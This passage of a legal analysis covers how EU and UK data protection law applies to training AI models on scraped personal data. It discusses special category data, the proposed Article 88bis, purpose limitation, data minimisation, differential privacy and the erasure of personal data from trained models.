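Article 9's separate prohibition on processing special category data still applies when all three steps are passed, and the CJEU reads those categories broadly. Data count as health data if someone could deduce a person's state of health from them, even if the deduction is wrong. Hanna's question about tools for numb fingers would probably count as health data even if she had never mentioned diabetes.

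Any large collection of web pages or social media posts will contain sensitive data. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the CJEU held that when a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data at the time, Article 9 prohibits processing the entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, the ruling means that a single post about someone's illness could make it unlawful to process a collection of billions of pages.

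The most promising exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB stresses that the person must have intended, through a clear affirmative act, to make the information accessible to everyone, so public availability alone is not enough. Hanna chose to post on an open forum, which supports applying the exception, but she used a pseudonym and may have thought she was disclosing nothing about herself as a teacher in a particular town. If her colleague had written the post, the exception would not apply, because only Hanna can give up her own protection.

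The Cologne court accepted most of this. It was certain that Meta's training data would include special category data, and it applied the exception only to what users had disclosed about themselves in public posts. It could find no exception for what users had posted about other people's health, religion or sexuality.

The Cologne court allowed the training anyway, relying on a 2019 CJEU ruling about search engines. A search engine also handles sensitive data that it did not seek, and the CJEU had held that the prohibition takes effect for the operator only when an affected person asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court reasoned that when AI training does not target sensitive data, the prohibition must likewise be "activated" by a request from the person concerned to remove their data from the post or the training set.

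The comparison with search engines is not very persuasive. People cannot look through a training set the way they can search for their own names. Developers also cannot undo training as easily as a search engine can remove a result, which it can do within days of a complaint. The CJEU has also rejected the argument that Article 9 applies only to companies that want sensitive information. The Cologne court distinguished the CJEU's rulings because they concerned personalised advertising and orders from an online pharmacy.

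The court also found support in the AI Act. The Act's drafters knew that developers train on huge quantities of text and images, and the court reasoned that they would have created an exception if they had thought this unlawful under Article 9. But the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as the court noted earlier in the judgment, so the lack of an exception is weak evidence about what the GDPR permits. The court made a much stronger practical argument that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it nearly impossible to train a large generative model lawfully under the GDPR, because no filter catches everything and developers can't ask everyone for explicit consent. The court said it might need to refer the question to the CJEU if the case went to a full trial.

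The EDPB has not resolved the conflict either. In its 2024 opinion, it restated the CJEU's strict rule but left Article 9 out of its analysis. In its 2026 draft on scraping, it tolerates sensitive data that slip past a developer's filters. This approach is workable but hard to ground in the text of Article 9. At present, training on web data depends on courts and authorities choosing not to apply that text literally.

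### How the Digital Omnibus would change the test

The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to address both legitimate interests and incidental sensitive data. The new article on legitimate interests began as Article 88c in the Commission's November 2025 proposal.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported the idea provided the law included safeguards, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe (2026). Member states were more hostile. In March, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reported that member states had removed several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR but had not settled the AI provisions. A compromise text of 15 April then rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The article was still missing in June. Truth on the Market's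 *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the reform had moved into EDPB guidance and recitals, which explain a law but do not bind like its articles.

In the autumn, a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, restored the provision as Article 88bis. European education unions objected in ETUCE's statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped safeguards in the Commission's version, including protections for children and rules on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that negotiators had added a right to object by early October, after several countries pressed for it.

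The Council adopted its position on 21 October. The main differences from current law, as Cornelißen describes them, are these:

| | Current law | Council position |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI | Article 88bis names it expressly |
| Balance against people's rights | Required | Still required |
| Right to object | Applies if the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task | Applies to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis |
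| Special category data in training sets | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed if incidental and residual; the company must delete what it finds or, if it cannot, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Pseudonymised data | Personal or not depending on who holds them, under the CJEU's 2025 ruling | A new Article 25a writes a similar rule into the GDPR |

The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, but Article 25a partly achieves what the Commission wanted from the change. If a recipient that cannot identify the people behind pseudonymised data passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again.

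The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company used personal data for AI, including decades-old posts and data about people who had never been its customers. It also argues that the added safeguards change nothing, because they refer to articles that companies already have to comply with.

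noyb is largely right about the safeguards. A developer that relies on legitimate interests already has to respect the right to object, so extending this right to other legal bases will make little difference to training. It also remains weaker than the unconditional opt-out that the EDPB recommends. The claim about an automatic interest goes too far on Cornelißen's reading. Article 88bis refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the balancing step, so a company could still lose.

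But courts may strike that balance differently once the GDPR mentions AI. ETUCE fears that the article would create a presumption that AI development has great social value, and the Cologne judgment makes this plausible. That court gave Meta's interest extra weight because the AI Act's recitals make general statements about European leadership. A GDPR article specifically about AI would give a like-minded court a better reason to do the same.

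Some governments also objected. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not contain rules for one technology. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. But Germany's vote is poor evidence that it opposed AI training, because its complaints were mainly about trade secrets and cookie rules, and it had been pressing for wider exemptions from the GDPR.

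Supporters argue that Europe needs a clear rule. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, but lawyers dispute whether they may, and that uncertainty is harder for a start-up to handle than for Meta. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament and one of its two negotiators on the package, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called an earlier retreat by the Council a step in completely the wrong direction.

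Legal certainty is a stronger argument for a clear rule than competitiveness. Such a rule would spare small developers some legal costs, but it would not give them the decades of user posts that Meta and Google have. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most for this reason. As a partial answer, Salla proposes bringing European data into trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least pay for it. The Council's position includes no such payment to the people whose data companies use.

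The rule on special category data would matter more for Hanna than Article 88bis. It would replace a prohibition that courts struggle to apply with a duty to remove such data once it is found. That is weaker than the CJEU's strict rule, but in one respect better for her than the Cologne judgment, because the developer would have to act when it found her post, even if she had never complained. The rule's value would depend on how hard developers had to look, since a company that must delete only what it happens to find has little incentive to search.

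Parliament may change any of this. Salla shares responsibility for the package with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who says she will accept no compromises on data protection. In early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members. Parliament expects to reach its position in February.

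## Can a model built for many purposes meet purpose limitation?

A developer with a valid legal basis for training must still satisfy purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides this principle into two parts. Under purpose specification, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Under compatible use, it may not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires processing "for specified purposes", so amending the GDPR alone could not abolish purpose specification.

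*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, is still the most detailed official explanation of the principle. The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, was interpreting the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR states the principle in nearly the same words. A controller must decide on its purpose by the time it collects the data, and must describe that purpose clearly enough to show which uses it covers and which it rules out. The Working Party considered "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually too vague. A company that states no proper purpose is not free to choose one later, because the actual purpose has to be worked out from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

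Several other duties depend on the purpose. Nobody can judge whether a company needs certain data, or how long it may keep them, without knowing what the data are for. If the purpose covers everything, almost any data will seem necessary.

### The compatibility test

The GDPR allows reuse of personal data based on consent or a specific law. It also allows reuse for scientific research, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. Commercial developers may find it hard to use this route in France, where private research without public funding must in principle meet five criteria set by the data protection authority, the CNIL. One criterion is that others can reproduce the results or apply them elsewhere, which is difficult if the developer keeps its methods secret.

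In all other cases the controller must assess compatibility. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists five factors in Article 6(4):

- Any link between the old purpose and the new one. In a 2023 judgment, which Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* quotes, the CJEU required "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link".
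- The context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller. The Working Party considered what a reasonable person would expect and how easily that person could have gone elsewhere.
- The nature of the data. The more sensitive they are, the less room there is for reuse.
- The possible consequences for the person. These include decisions by third parties and the distress of losing control over private information.
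- Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. The Working Party also counted extra notice, a chance to opt out, and measures that stop anyone from using the data to make decisions about the person.

The Working Party illustrated the test with a shop that delivers vegetable boxes. The shop can obviously use a customer's address every week to deliver the box. If it wants to pass the customer's details and purchase history to a nearby organic butcher, it has to weigh the factors first. If it secretly gives customers with Windows computers bigger discounts than those with Apple computers, that use of their data is very probably incompatible.

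The factors have no fixed weights, and strong safeguards can partly make up for a weak link between the original and new purposes. The controller also does the assessment itself. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary" for this reason. An authority can overrule the controller's assessment, but only if it learns about the new use.

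### The argument that general-purpose models cannot comply

Before a developer collects data, it must specify a purpose precise enough to show which uses are excluded. The argument against general-purpose models is that a developer scraping the web to build one does not know what its customers will do with the model, so it cannot specify such a purpose and may not collect the data.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on this question in 2024, and respondents with opposing interests largely accepted that a model's uses were unknown. Developers and some law firms said that open-ended uses made it hard to be explicit about the purpose of training, and some civil society groups said it was impossible. Developers wanted the ICO to interpret purpose limitation broadly when they reuse data. The law firm Cripps considered the principle extremely important, but argued that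 the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying it cannot work for generative AI.

The argument's weak point is that it conflates the purpose of training with the model's later uses. A developer could say that it processes Hanna's forum post only to produce a model that writes and classifies text, and that it has achieved this purpose when training ends. A customer that later runs the model on its own documents is processing other people's data and needs its own purpose. Regulators have broadly accepted this separation, which avoids an outright ban on general-purpose models but also means that the purpose of training has little to do with the uses that affect people most.

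### What regulators accept as a purpose

The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, published in February 2024, treats collecting scraped data, developing a model and developing an application based on the model as three different purposes. A developer that turned its own model into a recruitment tool would have to document the model and the tool separately and work out which personal data each one needed. To train a second model on the same dataset, it would have to check that this was compatible with its reason for collecting the data.

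The ICO considers "developing a generative AI model" too broad a purpose, because a developer that states only this will struggle to show why it needs particular types of data or how it passes the balancing test for legitimate interests. The ICO accepts that a purpose is harder to describe in the early stages, but it still expects the developer to consider how people might deploy the model and what functions it will have.

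The ICO kept this position after the consultation. Twelve of the 16 respondents to its survey on the subject agreed with its analysis, according to the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). Respondents on all sides also asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose for training, and the ICO said it would consider adding some to later guidance. That left developers with an example of a purpose that was too broad but none that was specific enough. The UK has since added a list of new purposes that automatically count as compatible. These include emergencies, crime and taxation but not AI training, according to the ICO's *Compatibility and the reuse of personal information* (2026).

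For the CNIL, when a system has one known use, such as counting passengers in photographs of trains, that use also defines the purpose of development. For a general-purpose system, the developer must state the type of system and list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. The CNIL would accept the development of a large language model able to answer questions, generate emails and computer code, translate, summarise, classify text, analyse feelings, "etc.", but not of "a generative AI model" with no list of capabilities. It also recommends, but does not require, that the developer name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions excluded by design and the conditions of use. According to the National Law Review, the CNIL later described this approach as a flexible application of purpose limitation.

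### Does such a purpose exclude anything?

The Working Party required a purpose to make clear what it excludes. The table applies this standard to the description that both regulators reject and the one the CNIL accepts.

| Proposed use | "Developing a generative AI model" | The CNIL's description of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer buys the scraped text to look up its customers | Outside the purpose | Outside the purpose |
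| The developer trains an image generator on the same collection | Within the purpose | Outside the purpose |
| A customer translates letters with the finished model | Within the purpose | Within the purpose |
| An employer ranks job applicants with the finished model | Within the purpose | Within the purpose, as text classification |

Even a vague purpose limits what the developer may do with the text it has collected, and the CNIL's version limits the developer further. But neither description restricts what people do with the finished language model. The "etc." also weakens the CNIL's list, because a developer could argue that it covers almost any task involving text.

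The CNIL's optional details would achieve more, because a developer that wrote "not for assessing job applicants" would have excluded a real use. Some providers already ban high-risk uses in their licences, as MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* reports, but mainly to limit their obligations under the AI Act, so these bans are poor evidence that purpose limitation has changed anything. The ICO gives developers credit for licence terms only if the terms contain data protection requirements and the developer can show that customers meet them.

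### A caption from 2012

Suppose a warehouse worker called Tomasz posts a photo of himself on a social network in 2012, with the caption "Back at the depot after two months off with depression. Thanks for all the cards!" In 2025 the network trains a language model on its users' public posts, including this one. An employer then uses a tool based on the model to rank job applications.

The network collected the caption to show it to other users, so training is a new purpose. The network must assess the five factors unless Tomasz consents. The last column of the table applies them to a rarer case, in which Tomasz is the job applicant and the tool reproduces what he wrote.

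| Factor | Training the model on the caption | Using the caption to assess Tomasz |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Weak. A line in the 2012 privacy policy about "improving our services" would probably be too vague to help. | None |
| Context | He was thanking colleagues and could not have foreseen chatbots. The network can contact him and offer a choice. | He was not writing for an employer. |
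| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data |
| Consequences | Probably slight, because models seldom reproduce text that appears only once | He may lose the job. |
| Safeguards | Advance notice, a working opt-out and the removal of names would help. | Any output filter has failed. |

Using the caption to assess Tomasz fails on every factor. Training on it is a closer case. The network might reasonably conclude that it can train on a caption about a beach holiday if it tells users in advance and respects their objections. Tomasz's caption should probably fail even then, because it concerns his mental health and has little connection with AI training. The network could not justify the training by pointing out that its competitors do the same. The Cologne court rejects that argument, and so does the ICO, particularly when people provided the data years earlier for something else.

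If the network had originally relied on Tomasz's consent, UK law would not let it use the five-factor test. It would normally have to ask him again, as RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) explains.

A company that scraped the caption in 2025 might avoid the test, because it collected the caption to train a model and so has not changed its purpose. The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* supports this reading, since its Article 8A starts from "the purpose for which the controller collected the data". The EU's Article 6(4) does not specify whose purpose counts. It would be odd if the network, which has a relationship with Tomasz, faced a stricter test than a company he has never heard of. The scraper would still have to pass the balancing test for legitimate interests, where Tomasz's expectations would count against it.

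Usually the applicant will be someone other than Tomasz. Suppose Inês, who has never posted about her health, applies for the job. The model has learned from thousands of posts like Tomasz's which turns of phrase tend to accompany depression, and the tool ranks her lower because of the wording of her cover letter. The employer collected the letter to choose between applicants and is using it for that, so there is no change of purpose to assess. Nobody is using Tomasz's caption either, unless the model still contains it. The GDPR does apply to the employer's assessment of Inês, including the rules on health data and automated decisions. But purpose limitation does not help her, even though the tool ranks her using patterns from posts that strangers shared with their friends.

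### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose a new rule to close this gap. Their main example is a university hospital that trains a model on recordings of psychiatric patients so that doctors can detect depression from speech. If the finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not prevent the hospital from selling it to an insurer, which could run it on callers to its hotline. The example is realistic, since heise online's *AI models* describes a company that offers software for recognising depressed job applicants by their voices.

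Under the proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were originally collected. This would apply even to anonymous models and bind everyone who later obtained a copy. Anyone who trained a model on another organisation's data, including anonymised data, would have to find out why that organisation had collected the data and keep to the same purpose. Developers would also have to assess how others might reuse the model and, if high-risk uses were possible, enter it in a public register.

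The main benefit would be to protect people like Inês, who are not in the training data and so have no rights over it. Patients could also volunteer recordings for research with more confidence about where the resulting model would be used. An authority could stop the insurer from using the hospital's model at all, without waiting for a caller to discover and prove that it had harmed them.

The rule would work much better for the hospital's model than for a general-purpose one, because its effect depends on what counts as the purpose of collection. If that means the reason a forum or social network first collected people's posts, almost no current general-purpose model could comply. Hanna's gardening forum did not collect her question so that companies could train AI. If it means the developer's purpose in scraping the forum, a description like the CNIL's would still allow an employer to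 use the model to rank applicants. The register would still have some value in that case, because authorities would know which powerful models exist and what risks their developers foresee.

Openly released weights are harder to control. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that their rule would not ban publication, since a developer could publish the weights with a stated purpose that binds every user. But the developer cannot take copies back or see how people use them. An employer could run the model on its own server for a forbidden purpose, and an authority would probably never find out.

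Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want authorities to step in before release. Developers would need permission to publish the weights of a model with potential high-risk uses. The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which users send requests to the developer's servers without receiving the model. The developer could then refuse customers with incompatible purposes, much as it can cut off an agent that exceeds its permitted task. However, nearly every capable language model can rank job applicants, so nearly every open release would need permission. Hosted access would also take away much of what people want from open weights, including running a model privately and modifying it freely. A refusal in Europe would not stop an employer from downloading a similar model already published elsewhere.

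## What can data minimisation remove from training?

Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so a broad purpose weakens the limit. A company training a model to sort invoices could hardly claim to need Hanna's question about secateurs. A developer whose model is meant to answer questions on any subject can say that her post contains gardening knowledge and a real example of how people describe numbness.

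### Is every page necessary?

Developers can go further and argue that the scale of training makes all the data necessary. Models generally improve with more training data, and nobody can tell in advance which pages will help, so any cut might make the model worse. In its 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB accepts that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. But it expects developers to assess what they need before they scrape, and it warns that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial to showing necessity.

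Developers already discard a lot of data for reasons other than privacy. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of web images with captions. Its curators downloaded 16.8 billion images and kept 12.8 billion, after filtering out offensive material and anything that overlapped with their test data. If curators can remove nearly a quarter of the images for those reasons, they can probably remove some more to protect privacy.

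A developer can also test whether a type of data is necessary by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing them. CommonPool's curators did this with faces. Models trained on blurred faces performed about as well on the curators' benchmarks as models trained on visible ones, so recognisable faces were not necessary for the abilities those benchmarks measured. The result covers only one type of data and models that match images with text, and a developer that wanted its model to recognise film stars would presumably see a difference. Each comparison also requires another training run. Small models take less compute to train, but testing them may not reveal what a large model would lose.

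Such tests make sense for categories of data, not for single items. Removing one post from trillions of words has no measurable effect, so no single post is necessary, but a developer that removed every post on that basis would have nothing left. The Cologne court had a similar problem in mind when it refused to make Meta justify each item. The test is more useful for a category such as phone numbers, because a model learns no more about language from a real phone number than from an invented one.

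### What remained in a cleaned dataset

CommonPool's curators knew their images would include sensitive material, and their download software blurs faces by default. Hong and colleagues checked how well the cleaning had worked. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection (12.8 million samples). They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in any text within the images, and inspected the flagged documents by hand.

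They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children. From the sample, they estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people they could also find online, and at least 100 million faces that the blurring had missed. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software misses some personal information and the text searches focused on English.

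On that estimate, about one sample in 94,000 is a CV. Deleting all of them would not noticeably shrink the collection, so the argument from scale does not justify keeping them, although finding them is difficult. CommonPool is not a chatbot's training set, but its curators took it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that language model developers also use, so those developers' text collections probably contain similar material.

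*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law firm blog Privacy World, objects that the EDPB's draft asks developers to filter data that the EDPB admits they may not be able to describe. It argues that developers will in practice comply by keeping "a defensible record of diligence" rather than by showing that they have reduced the intrusion. This fairly describes a developer that only lists its filters, but Hong and colleagues' method partly addresses the problem. A developer that cannot inspect billions of items can still inspect a random sample before and after filtering, and an authority could ask for the results.

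### Leaving out sites and people

The easiest way to remove personal data is not to crawl the pages that contain them. The EDPB suggests skipping social networks used mainly by minors, pages behind a login, and directories where anyone can look up a person's address. This excludes whole categories of data, but not sensitive facts on ordinary sites such as a gardening forum. Hong and colleagues found 22 samples that gave someone's full name together with their sexual orientation, and eight of these came from news sites, which few developers would exclude. Broader exclusions also remove useful material. Without patients' forums, for example, a model would be trained on fewer descriptions of symptoms in people's own words.

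The EDPB also wants developers to skip sites that oppose scraping through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA. Skipping these sites reduces the amount of data collected, though a site owner's objection is little indication of whether the data are necessary. The forum's owner decides whether to object, so Hanna has no choice. An objection can also come after the pages have been copied. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites restricted AI crawlers, and its download software does not check a site's current robots.txt file. When Hong and colleagues ran the software, 21.4% of the links failed, about a fifth of them due to a lack of permission.

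Individual opt-outs would let Hanna choose, but only if she knew about the dataset. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list where people identify their accounts on particular sites, if possible before collection begins. To leave Hanna out, the developer would have to keep her username, and it would still collect whatever other people had written about her. Some dataset curators have also declined responsibility. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

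Researchers have also tried to stop models from learning from data by altering it before publication in ways too small for people to notice. Zhang and colleagues report that these methods often fail under common training techniques. Much of this work concerns images, so it would not help Hanna much with a text post.

### Identifiers and duplicates

After collection, software can search the data for identifiers by their format, as the EDPB recommends, or by their context, which helps with names and addresses. Hong and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio, which does both, and it often mistook random digits for account or identity numbers. Deleting everything such a tool flags would therefore remove harmless text, and people cannot check each result across billions of items. A language model could identify Hanna's post as being about her health, but running one over an entire training set takes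 far more computation than matching patterns.

Names are especially difficult to handle. About 113,000 of the 12.8 million samples mentioned well-known people, and a name-detection tool cannot distinguish an actor's name from a job applicant's. Deleting every name would remove much of what the model could have learned about politics and history, while keeping famous names would require someone to decide who counts as famous. The EDPB suggests replacing direct identifiers with placeholders, which preserves the rest of the sentence but removes the information about who did what.

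CommonPool's curators found that their face detector caught 90.5% of faces, while a commercial alternative from Amazon caught 93.8%. In a collection with a billion faces, their detector would miss about 95 million, over 30 million more than Amazon's. Hong and colleagues think speed and price plausibly explain the choice. An authority applying the minimisation principle could reasonably ask a large company why it used the weaker tool. Blurring the detected faces is also optional, and the published list of face positions makes the faces easier to extract.

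Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers remove only some personal information from the training data, a model may memorise more of what remains.

Removing duplicates makes memorisation less likely with little downside, but it leaves one copy of each text in place. It also misses the same fact stated in different words, such as a reply to Hanna that mentions her diabetes. Developers may also repeat texts later to give better sources more weight. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), a report on a small Google language model, states that the model's training mixture could include a single document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three.

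### Synthetic data and deletion

Synthetic data are text or images generated by software, and the EDPB wants developers to consider them before collecting real data. They work well for replacing phone numbers or inventing sample letters from patients. For an entire general-purpose model, they mostly shift the data protection problem to the model that generates the text, which has usually been trained on scraped text and may repeat what it memorised. Generated text also tends to lack some of the variety and oddity of human writing.

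Retention limits apply to the data that remains. Under *Data minimisation*, audit guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, developers should review the relevance of personal information at each stage before launch, justify what they keep and confirm that they have deleted the rest. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the EDPB's draft to mean that developers should delete sensitive data from their datasets immediately after collection.

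Deleting the raw text after training prevents its theft and reuse, but removes nothing from the model. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the text, since they want it for their next model. Deletion also makes privacy harder to protect, because testers need the original passages to check whether the model has memorised them. For a public dataset, deletion may come too late. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times by the time of the audit, and the curators cannot delete those copies.

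### Differential privacy

Most of these measures require someone to recognise the personal data first. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting the influence of every training example, personal or not. In ordinary training, software uses each batch of text to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Differentially private training caps how much any one example can contribute to that adjustment, then adds random noise to obscure whether the example was in the batch.

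The formal guarantee compares two training runs. Let D be the full dataset and D′ the same dataset with one example blanked out. M is the training method, which involves chance, and S is any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one example can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Lower values give more protection.

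VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, one training example can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose a model that had never seen Hanna's post would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing her phone number. If the post appears in one training example, that chance can rise to at most about 7.4 in a million. The same limit applies to the chance that the number appears at least once in 1,000 answers, so the guarantee does not depend on how many questions a tester asks.

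The VaultGemma Team also tested whether the model had memorised its training data. It took about a million passages from that data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the actual next 50. The team detected no memorisation, even when it counted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

#### A guarantee for sequences, not people

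An "example" in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If Hanna's phone number appears in *k* sequences, the limit on their combined influence rises from e² to e^(2*k*). The table continues the example of the one-in-a-million guess.

| Sequences containing her number | Largest possible increase | Highest chance that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
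| 3 | about 400 times | 0.04% |
| 5 | about 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million times | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real risk is likely much lower. But seven is also the most times Google's mixture could include the same document, and Google counts each copy separately. A few archive sites that had copied the forum could have the same effect. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, a Google blog post, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

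They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when a developer can tell which data belong to which user. A social network could do that for its accounts, but not for what people write about each other. A developer that scrapes the web cannot, because it has no reason to connect the username rosebed71 with the teacher on the school's staff page.

#### What the protection costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B. It answered 11% of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly, against 40% for Gemma 3. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 52% against 71%, but on a test of social reasoning the gap was only three points. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy protection does not explain the whole difference. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

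The large gap on TriviaQA is probably because many quiz facts appear in only a few places on the web. The method cannot distinguish a rare fact about a medieval bishop from a rare fact about Hanna, so it suppresses both.

This loss of performance makes it hard to argue that minimisation requires differential privacy for a general-purpose model, since a model five years behind is not an equally effective alternative under the EDPB's necessity test. Even with differential privacy, the developer still scrapes and processes all the text. The technique gives more support to a claim that the finished model is anonymous.

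A developer could apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, for instance on patients' letters. That would protect the patients, but the VaultGemma Team points out that the model may already have memorised private information during pretraining, so calling it "private" could create a false sense of security.

### What Ireland's authority obtained

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest developers, and it prefers to raise concerns before a product launches. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026), a report on the DPC's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes this largely voluntary process. When it published the report in September 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that it had secured "significant improvements" in several areas, including data minimisation. The announcement gives no examples and does not state how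 much data any company removed, so by itself it is weak evidence of a meaningful constraint.

LinkedIn planned to start training on its users' data in November 2025. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025), the DPC reviewed the plan and made recommendations, after which LinkedIn reduced the range of personal data it would use, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that Meta also had to adopt minimisation measures and protections for under-18s, and that the DPC had not approved either company's processing. Excluding teenagers' accounts does remove data from training, and a platform that knows its users' ages can do this fairly reliably. The filters are harder to judge without a measurement of what they miss. The DPC gave LinkedIn five months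 to report on whether its measures worked.

The clearest example came on 4 December 2026, when the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their agents could reach. They did so after talks with the DPC, which makes the cause unusually clear. If they keep their word, an entire source will stay out of training, including messages from people who never used the agents.

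Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, a promise that will be harder to keep. A company can keep a health app's records out of training by not using the app as a source, but to keep out a remark like Hanna's, it would have to recognise health information in everything else it collects.

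## Can a person be erased or corrected in a trained model?

Once a model has been trained on personal data that minimisation failed to keep out, the people concerned have to rely on their individual rights. If Hanna learns that a developer used her forum post, she can demand erasure or object to further use. If a chatbot gives a false answer about her, she can demand a correction. In practice, such a demand could mean any of four things.

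| What Hanna might want | What the developer would do | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete my post from the training set | Find every stored copy and delete it | Whatever the current model learned from it |
| Do not train on it again | Keep an exclusion list and apply it before each new training run | The current model, until the developer withdraws it |
| Keep it out of the answers | Filter the answers, or train the model to avoid them | The information in the model |
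| Remove its effect on the model | Retrain without the post, or approximate the result | Whatever the model can infer from other people's data |

Deleting the stored text is the easiest of these tasks, but it is harder than deleting a customer's record from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers rarely organise training data by the person it came from. A search for "rosebed71" would find Hanna's post but might miss a reply that quotes it without her username. With photographs, the developer must also decide whether a request covers family pictures, or pictures with the person only in the background.

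When people have complained, companies have mostly offered to change future training or the model's answers. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave deleted posts out of later training. When OpenAI was asked in 2024 to correct a person's date of birth, it replied that it could not and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Neither offer removes anything from the model people are already using.

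An exclusion list can still help a lot in the long run, because developers regularly replace their models. If a developer trains the replacement from scratch on a cleaned dataset, Hanna's post no longer influences the model. The replacement may take much longer than the month or so the GDPR allows for a response. This approach also fails if the new model is trained on text that the old one generated, and it doesn't affect copies of the old model that other people have downloaded.

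### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove a post's effect is to train a new model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) uses this as its standard. A method has unlearned some data if it could produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without that data. The definition has to refer to probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. For the same reason, nobody can confirm from a model's parameters that Hanna's post played no part in them, and the only proof is a record of how the developer trained the model.

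*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls retraining infeasible for models with tens of billions of parameters. Developers have already trained these models once, so the difficulty is retraining them for each request. They could retrain for several requests at once, but Bogen and colleagues note that this might still mean many training runs for a single model.

#### Splitting the data into shards

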